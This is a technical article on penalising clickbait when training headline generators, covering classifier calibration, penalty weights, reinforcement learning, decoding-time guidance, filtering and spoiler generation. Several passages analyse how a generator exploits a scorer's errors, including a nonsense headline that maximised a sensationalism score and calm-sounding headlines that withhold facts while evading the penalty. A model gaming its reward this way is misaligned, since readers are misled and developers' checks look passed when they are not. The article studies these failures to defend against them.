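A classifier used as a penalty has to compare headlines for the same article, but test sets mostly compare headlines for different articles. Grigorev's results suggest that these are different skills. He trained a simple model on each part of the data separately. Its mean squared error was 0.039 with only the tweet's text and 0.044 with only the linked article's paragraphs, even though the raters judged the tweets without the article. Presumably some topics, such as celebrity gossip, tend to come with baity tweets. Learning this will improve a classifier's score on the test set, but it won't help a generator choose between two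 headlines about the same salmonella recall.

Detectors also transfer badly to other data. Molina and colleagues' four detectors all gave the same answer on only 47% of headlines, although the paper reports accuracies of 93%, 93% and 90% for three of them on their own data. If those accuracies had held on the new headlines, the three would have agreed at least 76% of the time, and adding a fourth with 90% accuracy would have left agreement at 66% or more. So either some of the detectors were much less accurate on the new headlines, or they had learned different definitions of clickbait. The second explanation is plausible because one of the three was trained on labels from volunteers' judgments and the other two on labels based on assumptions about publishers.

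Grigorev had a similar experience when he collected 244,500 Facebook posts and labelled them by the page they came from. A classifier trained on them separated the two kinds of page very well, but adding its output to his competition model reduced the error only from 0.0331 to 0.0327. Knowing which posts resemble BuzzFeed's barely improved the model's predictions of what raters consider clickbait.

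The biggest problem is that the test set stays the same while the generator changes. The hybrid detector's miss rate of 10.4% is an average over headlines that people wrote without trying to fool it. Suppose a generator writes 20 clickbait headlines for an article, and the detector has an independent 10.4% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 89%. Because that headline gets the clicks without the penalty, training makes others like it more probable, even if the generator has no intention to deceive.

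Human writers also adapt to detectors. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher who co-wrote the four-detector study, told Penn State that detecting fake news "becomes a bit of a cat and mouse game" because writers learn which features detectors look for. Anđelić and colleagues warn that the language patterns they found could help people write clickbait that evades detection.

Their error analysis suggests that such clickbait would have a neutral tone and leave out context. The language models generally missed clickbait of this kind, such as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which doesn't identify the man. Across different prompts, they also wrongly flagged a headline that translates as "Sensation: Niko Kovač is Bayern's new coach", which gives the whole story. A penalty with these errors would push a generator toward neutral-sounding headlines that withhold facts.

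Tests on newer or machine-written headlines would help, but existing tests are limited. Anđelić and colleagues used headlines spanning 25 years but don't report results by year. Nofar and colleagues tested their BERT model only on clickbait from GPT-4o, which also wrote the clickbait they trained it on. Their results don't show how the model would handle clickbait from another generator, let alone one trained against it.

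### Checks to run before training

The first thing to test is calibration, because the penalty is calculated from the classifier's score. A classifier is well calibrated if the headlines it scores at around 0.7 have an average human rating of around 0.7. To check this, a developer can sort held-out headlines into ten groups by score and compare the average score with the average rating in each group. If every score is too high by the same amount, training isn't affected, because the penalty rises equally for all headlines for an article. But if the scores cover a narrower range than the ratings, the penalty is too weak. For example, if headlines that people rate from 0.2 to 0.8 get scores from 0.4 to 0.6, the penalty is only a third as strong as λ suggests. The developer can correct this by fitting a rising curve from scores to human ratings on half of the held-out headlines and checking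 it on the other half.

Classifiers that return a probability need extra care. The hybrid detector was trained on data in which half the texts were clickbait. Even if its probabilities were perfect on that data, a score of 0.5 would mean a probability of only about 0.24 in a newsroom where 24% of headlines are clickbait. The probability also doesn't measure how strong the clickbait is. If the classifier is nearly certain about both a moderate and a heavy case, the generator gets almost no credit for toning the heavy one down to the moderate one. Michaluk and colleagues call their predictions well calibrated, but they publish no measurement of calibration.

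The next check is whether the classifier works on publishers it hasn't seen. With the 2017 Webis corpus, a developer can train on 26 publishers, test on the one left out, and repeat for all 27. The result should be clearly better than always guessing the left-out publisher's average. Otherwise the classifier has probably learned which publishers write clickbait. Testing it on a few hundred recent headlines with fresh ratings would show whether it still works on current ones. It's also worth having people rate headlines from the generator, both before click training and after click training with no penalty, since those are closer to what the classifier will score.

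Neither check shows whether the classifier reacts to withheld facts, so the last one uses pairs of headlines for the same article. In some pairs, both headlines state the same facts, but one is worded more sensationally. In the others, both are worded calmly, but one withholds the fact. Molina and colleagues ran a similar test on human readers, giving each reader one of eight headlines for the same story that differed only in which clickbait feature they used.

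The two headlines in each pair should differ only in the detail withheld. "Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella" can be paired with "Tilbrook recalls one of its spreads over salmonella", which withholds only the product. "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella" is a poor match because it also drops the company's name. Anđelić and colleagues found that names are more common in ordinary headlines than in clickbait, so a classifier might react to the missing name instead of the missing product.

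Michaluk and colleagues' "baitness" score, one of the measures in their detector, is simple enough to work out by hand. It is the average of four parts:

baitness = (eye-catching + curiosity + sentiment + ease of text) / 4

The eye-catching part depends on capitals, numbers and punctuation such as exclamation marks. The curiosity part counts words like "you", superlatives, words like "might" and a list of typical clickbait words. It is zero for all the headlines below, including the two that withhold the product. Assuming that the sentiment part is also zero, the published formulas give roughly these scores, depending slightly on which words count as stop words:

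| Headline | Product | Baitness |
|---|---|---|
| Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella | Stated | 0.07 |
| Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella! | Stated | 0.16 |
| Tilbrook recalls one of its spreads over salmonella | Withheld | 0.14 |
| Tilbrook recalls an undisclosed product over salmonella | Withheld | 0.07 |

An exclamation mark raises the clickbait score more than withholding the product's name does. The phrase "one of its spreads" raises the score only because its words are short and common, which makes the text easier to read. The increase disappears with the longer word "undisclosed".

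The same numbers show how large λ would have to be. Stating the product wins only if

λ > (clicks gained by withholding) / (clickbait score added by withholding)

Suppose withholding the product raises the click score by 0.12. With the wording "one of its spreads", baitness rises by about 0.064, so λ has to be above 1.9 for the penalty to outweigh that gain. If human raters put the difference at 0.35, a classifier that matched them would need a λ of only 0.34. With "an undisclosed product", no positive λ is enough, because baitness doesn't rise. Baitness is only one of the hybrid's inputs, and the full classifier might do better, so a developer should run the same headlines through it.

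The test needs a couple of hundred articles, because one proves little. People should write the headline pairs, since GPT-4o tends to mix up withholding and exaggeration when asked for one of them. Readers who see only the headline should confirm that only one version identifies the product, and raters should grade both. A classifier that ignores the withheld fact will score the withholding headline higher in about half the pairs. With 200 pairs, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than seven percentage points. The size of the score differences also matters, because a classifier that ranks the pairs correctly by a tiny margin still needs a very large λ. If the classifier responds strongly to loud wording but barely to withheld facts, a developer can still use it to discourage loud wording, but will need another penalty for withholding the product.

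## Adding the classifier's score to training or decoding

A developer can add the classifier's score at five points, from the generator's training loss to a final check on finished headlines. In the table, "clickbait" stands for the classifier's score and λ for the penalty weight. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Where the penalty attaches | Formula | What the classifier has to score |
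|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Minimise text loss + λ × clickbait | Every headline the generator writes in training |
| Reinforcement-learning reward | Maximise click score − λ × clickbait | Every headline the generator writes in training |
| Preference pairs | The winner is the headline with the higher click score − λ × clickbait | Each headline in the training data, once |
| Decoding | Log-probability of the next token − λ × clickbait of the text so far | Many unfinished versions of each headline |
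| Filtering | Highest click score among candidates with clickbait of at most c | Each finished candidate |

### A term in the training loss

Headline generators usually learn to imitate human-written headlines. Given an article, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token of the headline. The text loss is low when the tokens of the human-written headline get high probabilities. Adding the clickbait score to this loss seems like the most direct way to penalise clickbait.

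A Stanford student project from 2022 took this route. Elabd, Malde and Karanam, in *DeClickbaiting the News*, fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose language model, on the 2017 Webis corpus. The model read an article with its headline and wrote a new headline. They also fine-tuned a BERT classifier on the corpus, which got 85.3% of its test headlines right, about the same as the winner of the 2017 competition on a different sample. Their penalty is

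penalty term = −p × k

where p is the classifier's clickbait probability for the generated headline and k is a constant that they tuned. They add this term to the text loss.

As printed, the term rewards clickbait if k is positive, because training minimizes the loss and the loss falls as the clickbait probability p rises. With k = 2, a p of 0.9 changes the loss by −1.8, and a p of 0.1 changes it by only −0.2. Either a negative k or a plus sign in the code would fix this, but Elabd and colleagues don't give a value for k.

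Even with the right sign, the term might have no effect on training. Training calculates how a tiny change in each of the generator's weights would change the loss. But the classifier scores actual words, so the generator has to pick them first. Suppose at one position it gives "shocking" a probability of 0.6 and "new" 0.4, and picks the likelier word. If a small change in the weights lowers the 0.6 to 0.59, the headline still contains "shocking" and the classifier's score stays the same. The score therefore provides no signal to lower the probability further.

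The developer can get around this by feeding the classifier a blend of the two words' numerical representations, 60% "shocking" and 40% "new", so that its score responds to small changes. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which T5 and BERT don't do. The developer can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Elabd and colleagues don't explain how they handled the problem.

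Their results don't show whether the penalty worked, because they never measured how clickbaiting the new headlines were. They measured the new headlines' word overlap with the original headlines and the articles, and their similarity in meaning to the original headlines. A close match with an original headline is a bad sign if the original was clickbait. The version with the classifier penalty did best overall on these measures, but they don't report repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance. They had also trained T5 only on headlines that weren't clickbait, which could have made its output less clickbaiting without any penalty.

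Some of their example headlines are calmer but leave out something important. The new headline for a story about an unexploded bomb near the start of the Boat Race didn't mention the race. Another, from a version trained with article summaries instead of the classifier, gave the monthly fall in jobseekers but not the country, France.

The method also slows training. Fine-tuning T5 took 30 minutes on its own and more than three hours with both the classifier penalty and the summaries. Elabd and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to running every example through BERT.

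### A term in the reward

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of small changes because it never needs to know how the classifier's score responds to them. It only needs the score of each headline that the generator writes. A simple version, called REINFORCE, minimises

loss = −(reward − expected reward) × average log-probability of the headline's tokens

Training makes a headline's tokens more probable if its reward is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. With a penalty, the reward is the click score minus λ times the clickbait score.

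Xu and colleagues used the same method but rewarded a higher classifier score instead of penalising it. They trained their classifier, a "sensationalism" scorer, to distinguish 170,754 Tencent News headlines that had attracted many comments from headlines written by a summarisation model. On 100 test headlines labelled by 11 people, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A generator that only maximises such a score can exploit the scorer's errors. One nonsensical headline, which translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", scored 0.99996 out of 1.

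The standard remedy is to mix the reward loss with the imitation loss in fixed proportions, which keeps the text readable. Xu and colleagues argued that the proportions should depend on the headline that a person wrote for the article. Their "auto-tuned" loss is

loss = (1 − s) × reward loss + s × imitation loss

where s is the sensationalism score of the human-written headline. If that headline is already sensational, s is close to 1 and the generator mostly imitates it. If it's dull, imitating it would work against the reward, so the reward loss gets most of the weight. On average, the reward loss got 76% of the weight, and the generator still produced some unnatural phrases. They fixed this by dropping training headlines with scores below 0.1.

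Ten people judged headlines for 50 articles. They rated the auto-tuned generator's headlines "sensational" 60.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for a generator trained only by imitation, 51.8% for one that mixed the two losses equally, and 57.8% for the human-written headlines. The auto-tuned generator's lead over plain imitation is too large to be chance, but its lead over the human headlines could be. Its headlines were also about as fluent as the others.

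Even a scorer with 65% accuracy can move human judgments by 18 percentage points, so a mediocre classifier may still be useful as a penalty. However, the generator had learned several tactics, including curiosity gaps, such as a promise of ten laws of leadership "that you cannot think of". A single score for all these tactics doesn't let the developer control which ones change.

To turn the method into a penalty, a developer would subtract the score and also reverse the mix, so that the generator imitates human headlines with low clickbait scores. A generator that maximises a score finds text that the scorer rates too high, and some of this text is obvious nonsense. With the penalty, a generator still trained for clicks would instead find clickbait that the classifier rates too low. That text can look like an ordinary headline, so a developer who skims the output may not notice anything wrong.

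Many current systems add another term that keeps the generator close to its original version:

total = click score − λ × clickbait − β × log(p/p₀)

The symbols p, p₀ and β mean the same as in the formula for preference optimisation. The extra term protects well against "message message pity introduction", because a competent original model would almost never write it. It protects much less well against "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella", which any language model might write.

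A reward can also include a check on whether the headline is true. Chen, Wu and Ku (2023), in *HonestBait*, trained a Chinese headline generator with

reward = F + 0.4 × faithfulness + 0.6 × sensationalism

F measures the use of forward references, phrases that point ahead to something in the article. It's high when the generated headline uses the same kinds of forward reference that a second model predicts for a fake-news headline about the same story, so the reward encourages curiosity gaps. The faithfulness score comes from a model that checks whether the article supports the headline.

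Five readers compared the generated headlines with human-written ones for 100 articles. The share who found the generated headline more attractive was 11.25 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the human one, but the human headlines led by one point on faithfulness. A headline can pass a faithfulness check and still leave a curiosity gap. For example, an article about a recall of Tilbrook's peanut butter fully supports the claim that a food company recalled a popular spread, even though that claim names neither the company nor the product. Adding a faithfulness check to a clickbait penalty would discourage invented facts but not the omission of key facts.

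Chen and colleagues also report that 80.4% of their generator's headlines used forward references. But they measured this with the same model that had helped compute the reward, so some of that figure may reflect the model's errors. The same problem arises if a developer uses one classifier both to compute a penalty and to measure whether the penalty worked.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and memory because the generator has to produce new headlines throughout training and every scorer has to run on them. With its three scorers, *HonestBait* used about 22 GB of memory to process only 16 examples at a time, even though its generator was small by current standards.

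### Choosing the preference pairs

With preference optimisation, the developer can apply the penalty to the data before training starts. In each pair of headlines, the winner is the one with the higher click score minus λ times its clickbait score, rather than the one with more clicks. A simpler version drops every pair in which the winner's clickbait score is above some limit. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard fine-tuning on A/B tests, without such a correction, raised the share of generated headlines with the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

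This takes little compute because the classifier scores each headline only once. The developer could therefore use a much slower detector, such as the one that sends several requests to GPT-4o per headline, or pay people to rate some of the headlines. The classifier also doesn't score the generator's new headlines during training, which makes it harder for the generator to learn the classifier's individual errors.

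The generator can still learn the classifier's general bias from the pairs. Suppose the editors wrote four headlines for the peanut butter story and none of them names the product. The penalty may make the calmest of the four the winner, but no pair teaches the generator to name the product. If many tests look like this, the generator learns to withhold the key fact in calmer language. The developer can add a plain headline that states the fact, but no reader has seen that headline, so its click score has to come from a click predictor.

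Small differences between totals can also produce unreliable preferences. For example, if two headlines have click rates of 1.04% and 1.00% and clickbait scores of 0.36 and 0.30, their totals with λ at 1 are 0.68 and 0.70, so the second is preferred. The 0.06 gap in clickbait scores is well within a good classifier's usual error, and the gap in click rates may also be noise. The standard DPO loss doesn't take the size of the difference as an input, so it treats the second headline as clearly better. Leaving out pairs with nearly equal totals would avoid this but lose some data.

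### Changing token probabilities during decoding

Decoding is the step in which a finished model writes text one token at a time. A penalty at this step leaves the generator's weights alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to read unfinished text and predict whether the finished text would have a desired property. They then multiply two probabilities:

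new weight of a token = P(token) × P(property, given the text including that token)

and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

*FUDGE* tested its method on completing rhyming couplets. A second line succeeded if it had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. A program can check these requirements exactly, so success is much easier to judge than it is with clickbait. The unmodified model never met all three, a model fine-tuned for the task did so 21% of the time, and *FUDGE* did so 44% of the time. *FUDGE*'s lines scored somewhat lower for grammar than the unmodified model's.

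Aperstein and colleagues adapted the method to headlines. Their formula gives each candidate token the score

log p(token) + λpos × S_pos − λneg × S_cb

The clickbait score S_cb comes from a BERT classifier that reads the headline so far, including the candidate token. S_pos comes from a second BERT model that detects the ten listed tactics. For each tactic, the developer chooses a weight of 1 to encourage it, −1 to discourage it or 0 to ignore it.

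This penalty is milder than the *FUDGE* rule because it subtracts the clickbait probability itself, where *FUDGE* would add the logarithm of the probability that the headline isn't clickbait. Suppose a headline begins "Salmonella found in", and the model gives the token "this" a probability of 0.6 and "Tilbrook's" a probability of 0.3. The classifier gives the two continuations clickbait scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Choosing only between these two, and ignoring S_pos, the results are:

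| Rule | "this" | "Tilbrook's" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67% | 33% |
| Subtract the clickbait probability, λneg = 1 | 47% | 53% |
| Subtract the clickbait probability, λneg = 3 | 15% | 85% |
| Multiply by the probability of no clickbait (*FUDGE*) | 18% | 82% |

When λneg is 1, as in the published examples, the penalty can shift the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 2.7. If the generator strongly prefers a clickbait phrase after click training, the penalty may be too weak to stop the generator from using it.

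The classifier has to judge headlines before they are finished, so Aperstein and colleagues trained it on every prefix of every headline. A headline with ten tokens gives ten training examples, each labeled the same as the finished headline. They marked complete headlines with a full stop at the end. They also gave short prefixes less weight in the loss, since a first word such as "The" reveals little about what will follow.

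On held-out data, the classifier had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen clickbait headline had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the clickbait in this test, and the ordinary headlines came from Reuters, so the score may partly reflect how well the classifier tells GPT-4o-mini's writing from Reuters'. Aperstein and colleagues say that near-perfect separation is expected with this setup. They show a few headlines rewritten with and without the penalty, but report no scores or human ratings for them.

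Curiosity gaps are especially hard to score in an unfinished headline. After "Food company recalls a popular spread", the name could still follow, as in "Tilbrook's crunchy peanut butter", so a classifier can only learn that headlines with such an opening often end without the name. The opposite problem arises when the opening is already clickbait, such as "You won't BELIEVE". If every possible next token gives a clickbait score of about 0.99, the penalty lowers all of them equally and doesn't change which one the model picks.

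More directly, a developer could use the tactic model to give "curiosity gap" a weight of −1 while encouraging some other tactic. Aperstein and colleagues instead encourage curiosity gaps in their published examples. This penalty would also depend on labels taken from the prompts given to GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes wrote an exaggeration when asked for a curiosity gap.

The main advantage of adding the score during decoding is that the developer can change λneg from one headline to the next without retraining anything. However, each headline takes more computation to generate. Yang and Klein consider the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so a 12-token headline would need 2,400 classifier scores, and two guiding models would need 4,800. Their own classifiers were much smaller than the generator, which kept the computation manageable. The developer also needs the generator's token probabilities,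 which many commercial services don't provide in full. Yang and Klein also say their method can't guarantee that the finished text has the desired property.

### Filtering finished headlines

In the simplest option, the click-trained generator writes several headlines, and the developer scores them all and publishes the one with the highest click score among those below a clickbait limit. The developer could also choose the headline that maximizes click score minus λ times clickbait score. The classifier reads complete headlines, like those it was trained on, and the developer can replace it without changing the generator.

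Yang and Klein warn that this kind of filtering can be highly inefficient. If only 5% of a generator's headlines pass the limit, it has to write 20 on average to get one that passes. With 16 attempts per article, there is a 44% chance that none pass. This is most likely with a generator trained strongly for clicks, which also most needs filtering. Penalising the generator in training first would leave fewer headlines for the filter to reject.

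Filtering also selects for the classifier's mistakes, because clickbait that the classifier misses tends to have a high click score. Unlike reinforcement learning, filtering doesn't make the generator more likely to repeat those mistakes. A newsroom can show the three best candidates to an editor, who will notice if all three leave out which product the company recalled.

### Which headline wins at each penalty weight

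All five methods depend on how the classifier scores compare with the clicks that could be gained or lost. The table below gives three headlines for the peanut butter story, with click rates (in percent) and clickbait probabilities, both invented.

| Headline | Click rate | Clickbait probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Loud: You won't BELIEVE which popular spread could poison your family | 1.8 | 0.95 |
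| Quiet gap: Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The total is click rate − λ × clickbait probability, so λ is the number of percentage points of click rate that a certain case of clickbait costs. The quiet gap beats the loud headline if

1.5 − 0.20λ > 1.8 − 0.95λ, which means λ > 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4

and it beats the plain headline if

1.5 − 0.20λ > 1.0 − 0.05λ, which means λ < 0.5 / 0.15 ≈ 3.3

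So the quiet gap wins for every λ between 0.4 and about 3.3:

| λ | Plain | Loud | Quiet gap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.50 | Loud |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 1.46 | Loud |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.30 | Quiet gap |
| 3 | 0.85 | −1.05 | 0.90 | Quiet gap |
| 4 | 0.80 | −2.00 | 0.70 | Plain |

A developer who raises λ from zero until the loud headlines disappear will stop somewhere above 0.4. Readers still won't be able to tell which jar to throw out, even though the measured results will look very good, with the average clickbait score down from 0.95 to 0.20 and most of the extra clicks retained.

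A much larger λ makes the total more sensitive to classifier errors. At λ = 4, a classifier error of 0.1 changes the total by as much as 0.4 percentage points of click rate would, which is a lot when typical rates are between 1% and 2%. Suppose another informative headline has a click rate of 1.3% and a clickbait score of 0.12, while "Tilbrook issues statement on product" has 0.9% and 0.01. Their totals are 0.82 and 0.86, so the Tilbrook headline ranks higher even though it tells readers almost nothing.

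A better classifier helps more than a larger λ. If the classifier gave the quiet-gap headline a score of 0.60, it would win only for λ between about 0.86 and 0.91. With a score above about 0.61, it would never win, because for any λ either the loud headline or the plain one would have a higher total.

In reinforcement learning, the winner doesn't take everything, because of the term that keeps the generator close to its original version. With that term, the ideal generator gives each headline a probability proportional to

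original probability × e^(total / β)

If all three headlines were equally likely at the start, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the generator would write the quiet gap 78% of the time, the plain headline 14% and the loud one 8%. A developer who reads a few dozen outputs will still see some loud headlines, and may want to raise λ to get rid of them. Raising λ to 1.5 would reduce the loud headline's share to about 1% and increase the plain headline's to about 20%, but the quiet gap's share would still be 79%.

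### A fixed weight or a cap

A fixed λ puts a price on clickbait. The alternative is to cap the amount, which is easier to explain to an editor. In training, the cap c usually applies to the average over many headlines: the generator maximises the average click score while keeping the average clickbait score at or below c. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to do this, in which λ changes during training. After each batch of headlines,

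new λ = old λ + step size × (average clickbait − c)

with λ never going below zero. If the headlines are over the cap, λ rises and clickbait gets more expensive. If they're under it, λ falls.

The best evidence for this approach comes from chatbots. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot to be helpful while capping a harm score. They also trained seven versions, each with a different fixed weight between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the cap's changing λ, as judged by GPT-4. This result may not fully carry over to headlines, and a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have found a better fixed weight. Still, a cap could save a developer the work of training seven generators to find a decent λ.

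The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the scale of the click scores. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, notes that under a fixed penalty, an output that breaks the limit can still win if its reward is high enough. Suppose a major story has click scores of 4% for a plain headline and 6% for a loud one, with the same clickbait probabilities as before. At λ = 1, the totals are 3.95 and 5.05, so the loud headline wins, although the loud headline for the peanut butter story lost at the same λ. *SafeDojo* rescales rewards and penalty scores separately before combining them. For headlines, this would mean comparing each click score only with those of other headlines for the same article.

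A cap on the average clickbait score can still allow plenty of clickbait. With the three peanut butter headlines and a cap of 0.5, the best mix is 40% loud headlines and 60% quiet gaps, which averages a clickbait score of exactly 0.5 and a click rate of 1.62%. The changing λ would settle at 0.4, where the two headlines have the same total. For any cap between 0.05 and 0.20, the best mix would contain only plain headlines and quiet gaps, and λ would settle at about 3.3.

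λ may take a while to settle. At λ = 0.3, the generator writes loud headlines and goes over the cap, so λ climbs past 0.4. The generator then switches to quiet gaps and falls below the cap, so λ comes back down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes such swings as a common failing of this method and adds that models often break the limit during training. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could end up with a generator well over the cap, so it's worth checking several saved versions.

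*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a compromise that avoids the swings in λ. It keeps λ fixed but applies the penalty only when a batch's average is over the cap:

total = average click score − λ × max(0, average clickbait − c)

The developer still has to choose a large enough λ. In the peanut butter example with a cap of 0.5, the generator would gain by breaking the cap if λ were below 0.4. Above 0.4, the exact value matters much less than it does with an ordinary fixed penalty.

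Caps also work without reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward off against cost during decoding, without changing the model's weights. It also mentions SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which adds a safety limit to preference optimisation.

Publishers probably care more about individual headlines than averages, since readers see one headline at a time. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because the stricter rule is hard to guarantee in reinforcement learning. A filter can enforce the stricter rule exactly, though only on the classifier's score. Publishers could sensibly combine the two by limiting the average score in training and each headline's score before publication.

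A limit on each headline doesn't stop the quiet gap, though, because any limit from 0.20 up to just below 0.95 blocks the loud headline and lets the quiet gap win. The plain headline wins only if the limit is below 0.20. On the Webis scale, that would rule out any headline that three of five raters called "slightly" clickbaiting and the other two called "not" clickbaiting, so a newsroom would lose many harmless headlines.

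The developer would do better to widen the gap between the quiet and plain headlines' scores. Dai and colleagues found that an ordinary safety classifier's output was much less effective as a penalty than a model trained on both safety labels and comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The developer could collect similar comparisons by showing raters two headlines for the same article, such as the plain and quiet ones, and asking which is more clickbaity. Raters who have read the article are more likely to notice that one headline leaves out the product.

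## Generating spoilers for clickbait

In 2022, Hagen and colleagues defined the task of generating spoilers as producing the shortest text that satisfies the reader's curiosity, given a clickbait post and the article it links to. They wanted readers to see the answer beside the post and then decide whether to click. A penalty for withholding facts would depend on the same answer, so it matters how often generated spoilers are correct.

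### 5,000 posts and their spoilers

Several social media accounts spoil clickbait by hand, such as r/savedyouaclick on Reddit and @HuffPoSpoilers on Twitter. Hagen and colleagues collected 5,555 posts from five of them for the Webis Clickbait Spoiling Corpus 2022. They removed posts that were only jokes or whose article was no longer available, which left 4,204. To reach 5,000, they added 796 tweets from the 2017 corpus with a clickbait strength of at least 0.8 and found the spoilers for these tweets themselves.

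One annotator did most of the work and discussed randomly chosen and ambiguous cases with two colleagues. The annotator cut each spoiler to the fewest words needed, marked its position in the article, and removed advertisements and links by hand because no program did this reliably. The work took about 560 hours.

The spoilers fall into three types:

| Type | Posts | Average spoiler | Average article | Example |
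|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 2,125 | 3 words | 506 words | How to stop workout clothes from stinking: wash them |
| Passage | 1,999 | 24 words | 602 words | Whether New York's water fountains are safe: a sentence saying that all eight fountains tested met the state's guidelines |
| Multipart | 876 | 34 words | 890 words | Five foods a nutritionist avoids: added sugar, fried foods and three others, from different parts of the article |

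The training set has 3,200 posts, the validation set 800 and the test set 1,000. The paper's text gives the split as 80/20/20, which adds up to 120%. The real percentages are 64, 16 and 20.

The corpus has two weaknesses as training data for a penalty. All of its posts are clickbait with an answer in the article, so a model trained on it never learns to identify headlines that withhold nothing. The posts are also likely to be blatant, because the 796 tweets came from the top of the clickbait scale and people who run spoiler accounts presumably choose posts that are fun to spoil. The corpus probably contains few subtler headlines like "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella".

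### From one headline to its spoiler

*SemEval-2023 Task 5* (Fröbe, Gollub and colleagues, 2023) includes the corpus entry for a tweet by the website Lifehacker that reads "How to keep your workout clothes from stinking". The linked article opens with the observation that sweaty clothes stink, and suggests washing them in its eighth paragraph. The reference spoiler is the word "washing", at characters 276 to 283 of that paragraph.

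Hagen and colleagues' method first uses a classifier to predict the type of spoiler from the tweet followed by the article. The type should be "phrase" here. A model trained on that type then searches for the spoiler, using either question answering or passage retrieval.

With question answering, the model treats the tweet as a question. It gives every token in the article one score for being the start of the answer and another for being the end, and returns the stretch of text with the highest total. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

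| Candidate | Start score | End score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| washing | 6.1 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| washing your stuff | 6.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Sweaty clothes | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Passage retrieval treats the tweet as a search query, ranks the article's paragraphs and returns the top one. Here, the best it can return is the whole eighth paragraph, which is at least 283 characters long, even though the answer is one word.

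Articles are often too long for such models to process at once. *Mitigating Clickbait* (Pal, Das and Srihari, 2024) splits the article into overlapping windows of 384 tokens and takes the answer from the window where the model is most confident. Without a method like this, the model could miss a spoiler near the end of the article, where a publisher might well put it.

### Why word overlap undervalues good spoilers

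Nobody can read thousands of generated spoilers after every change to a model, so researchers compare them automatically with the reference. The most common score is BLEU-4:

BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the generated text that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference. For spoilers of fewer than four words, Hagen and colleagues only count sequences up to the length of the spoiler. Scores run from 0 to 100.

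This works well when the model copies exactly the right words, and badly otherwise. For the workout tweet, "washing" scores 100 and "put them in the laundry" scores 0. Under the plain formula, even "washing your stuff" scores 0, because the one-word reference contains no two-word sequences to match. Some programs add a small constant to avoid such zeros.

Longer spoilers have the opposite problem as well. Suppose a headline asks whether Tilbrook's peanut butter is safe, and the reference is "Tilbrook says all jars sold since March are safe to eat":

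| Generated spoiler | Correct? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilbrook says all jars sold since March are safe to eat | Yes | 100 |
| Tilbrook says no jars sold since March are safe to eat | No | 74 |
| Yes, if you bought it after February | Yes | 0 |

The dangerous answer scores 74 because it differs from the reference by only one word, while the useful answer scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

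Hagen and colleagues measured how often BLEU-4 misjudges spoilers by hand-checking a question answering model's spoilers for 500 posts, one per post, all from posts with passage spoilers. Counting a spoiler as correct if it had a BLEU-4 of at least 50 accepted no wrong spoilers but rejected 60 that a person would accept. Lowering the threshold to 10 still rejected 44 acceptable spoilers and accepted five wrong ones. All of these models copy their spoilers from the article, so the acceptable spoilers were rejected only because the model chose different text from the article. BLEU-4 should reject more acceptable spoilers from a model that writes its own sentences.

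BERTScore is meant to be more forgiving because it compares numerical representations of words, so "laundry" gets some credit for being close to "washing". But wrong answers about the same subject also get credit. On the same passage spoilers, a cutoff of 30 accepted 134 wrong answers and still rejected 21 right ones, while a cutoff of 50 accepted five and rejected 51. In the 2023 competition that Fröbe and colleagues describe, the last-placed entry had a BLEU-4 of 0 but a BERTScore of 83, and the winner's BERTScore was 93.

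More references per post would help a little. Michaluk and colleagues point out that the corpus also has spoilers that people wrote in their own words, though some posts lack one. A generated spoiler could get credit for matching either version, but would still have to use the same words as one of them.

### How well extraction works

RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, was the best classifier of spoiler types on the 826 test posts with phrase or passage spoilers. It was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "phrase". When multipart spoilers were included, DeBERTa, another BERT variant, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 73.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the three types, so always giving the same answer scores 33%.

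Question answering easily beat passage retrieval, even for passage spoilers, which surprised Hagen and colleagues. It also found the paragraph containing the spoiler more often, so the gap isn't only due to retrieval returning too much text. For phrase spoilers, DeBERTa's answer came from the right paragraph 76% of the time, compared with 44% for the best retrieval model. For passage spoilers, the figures were 55% and 29%.

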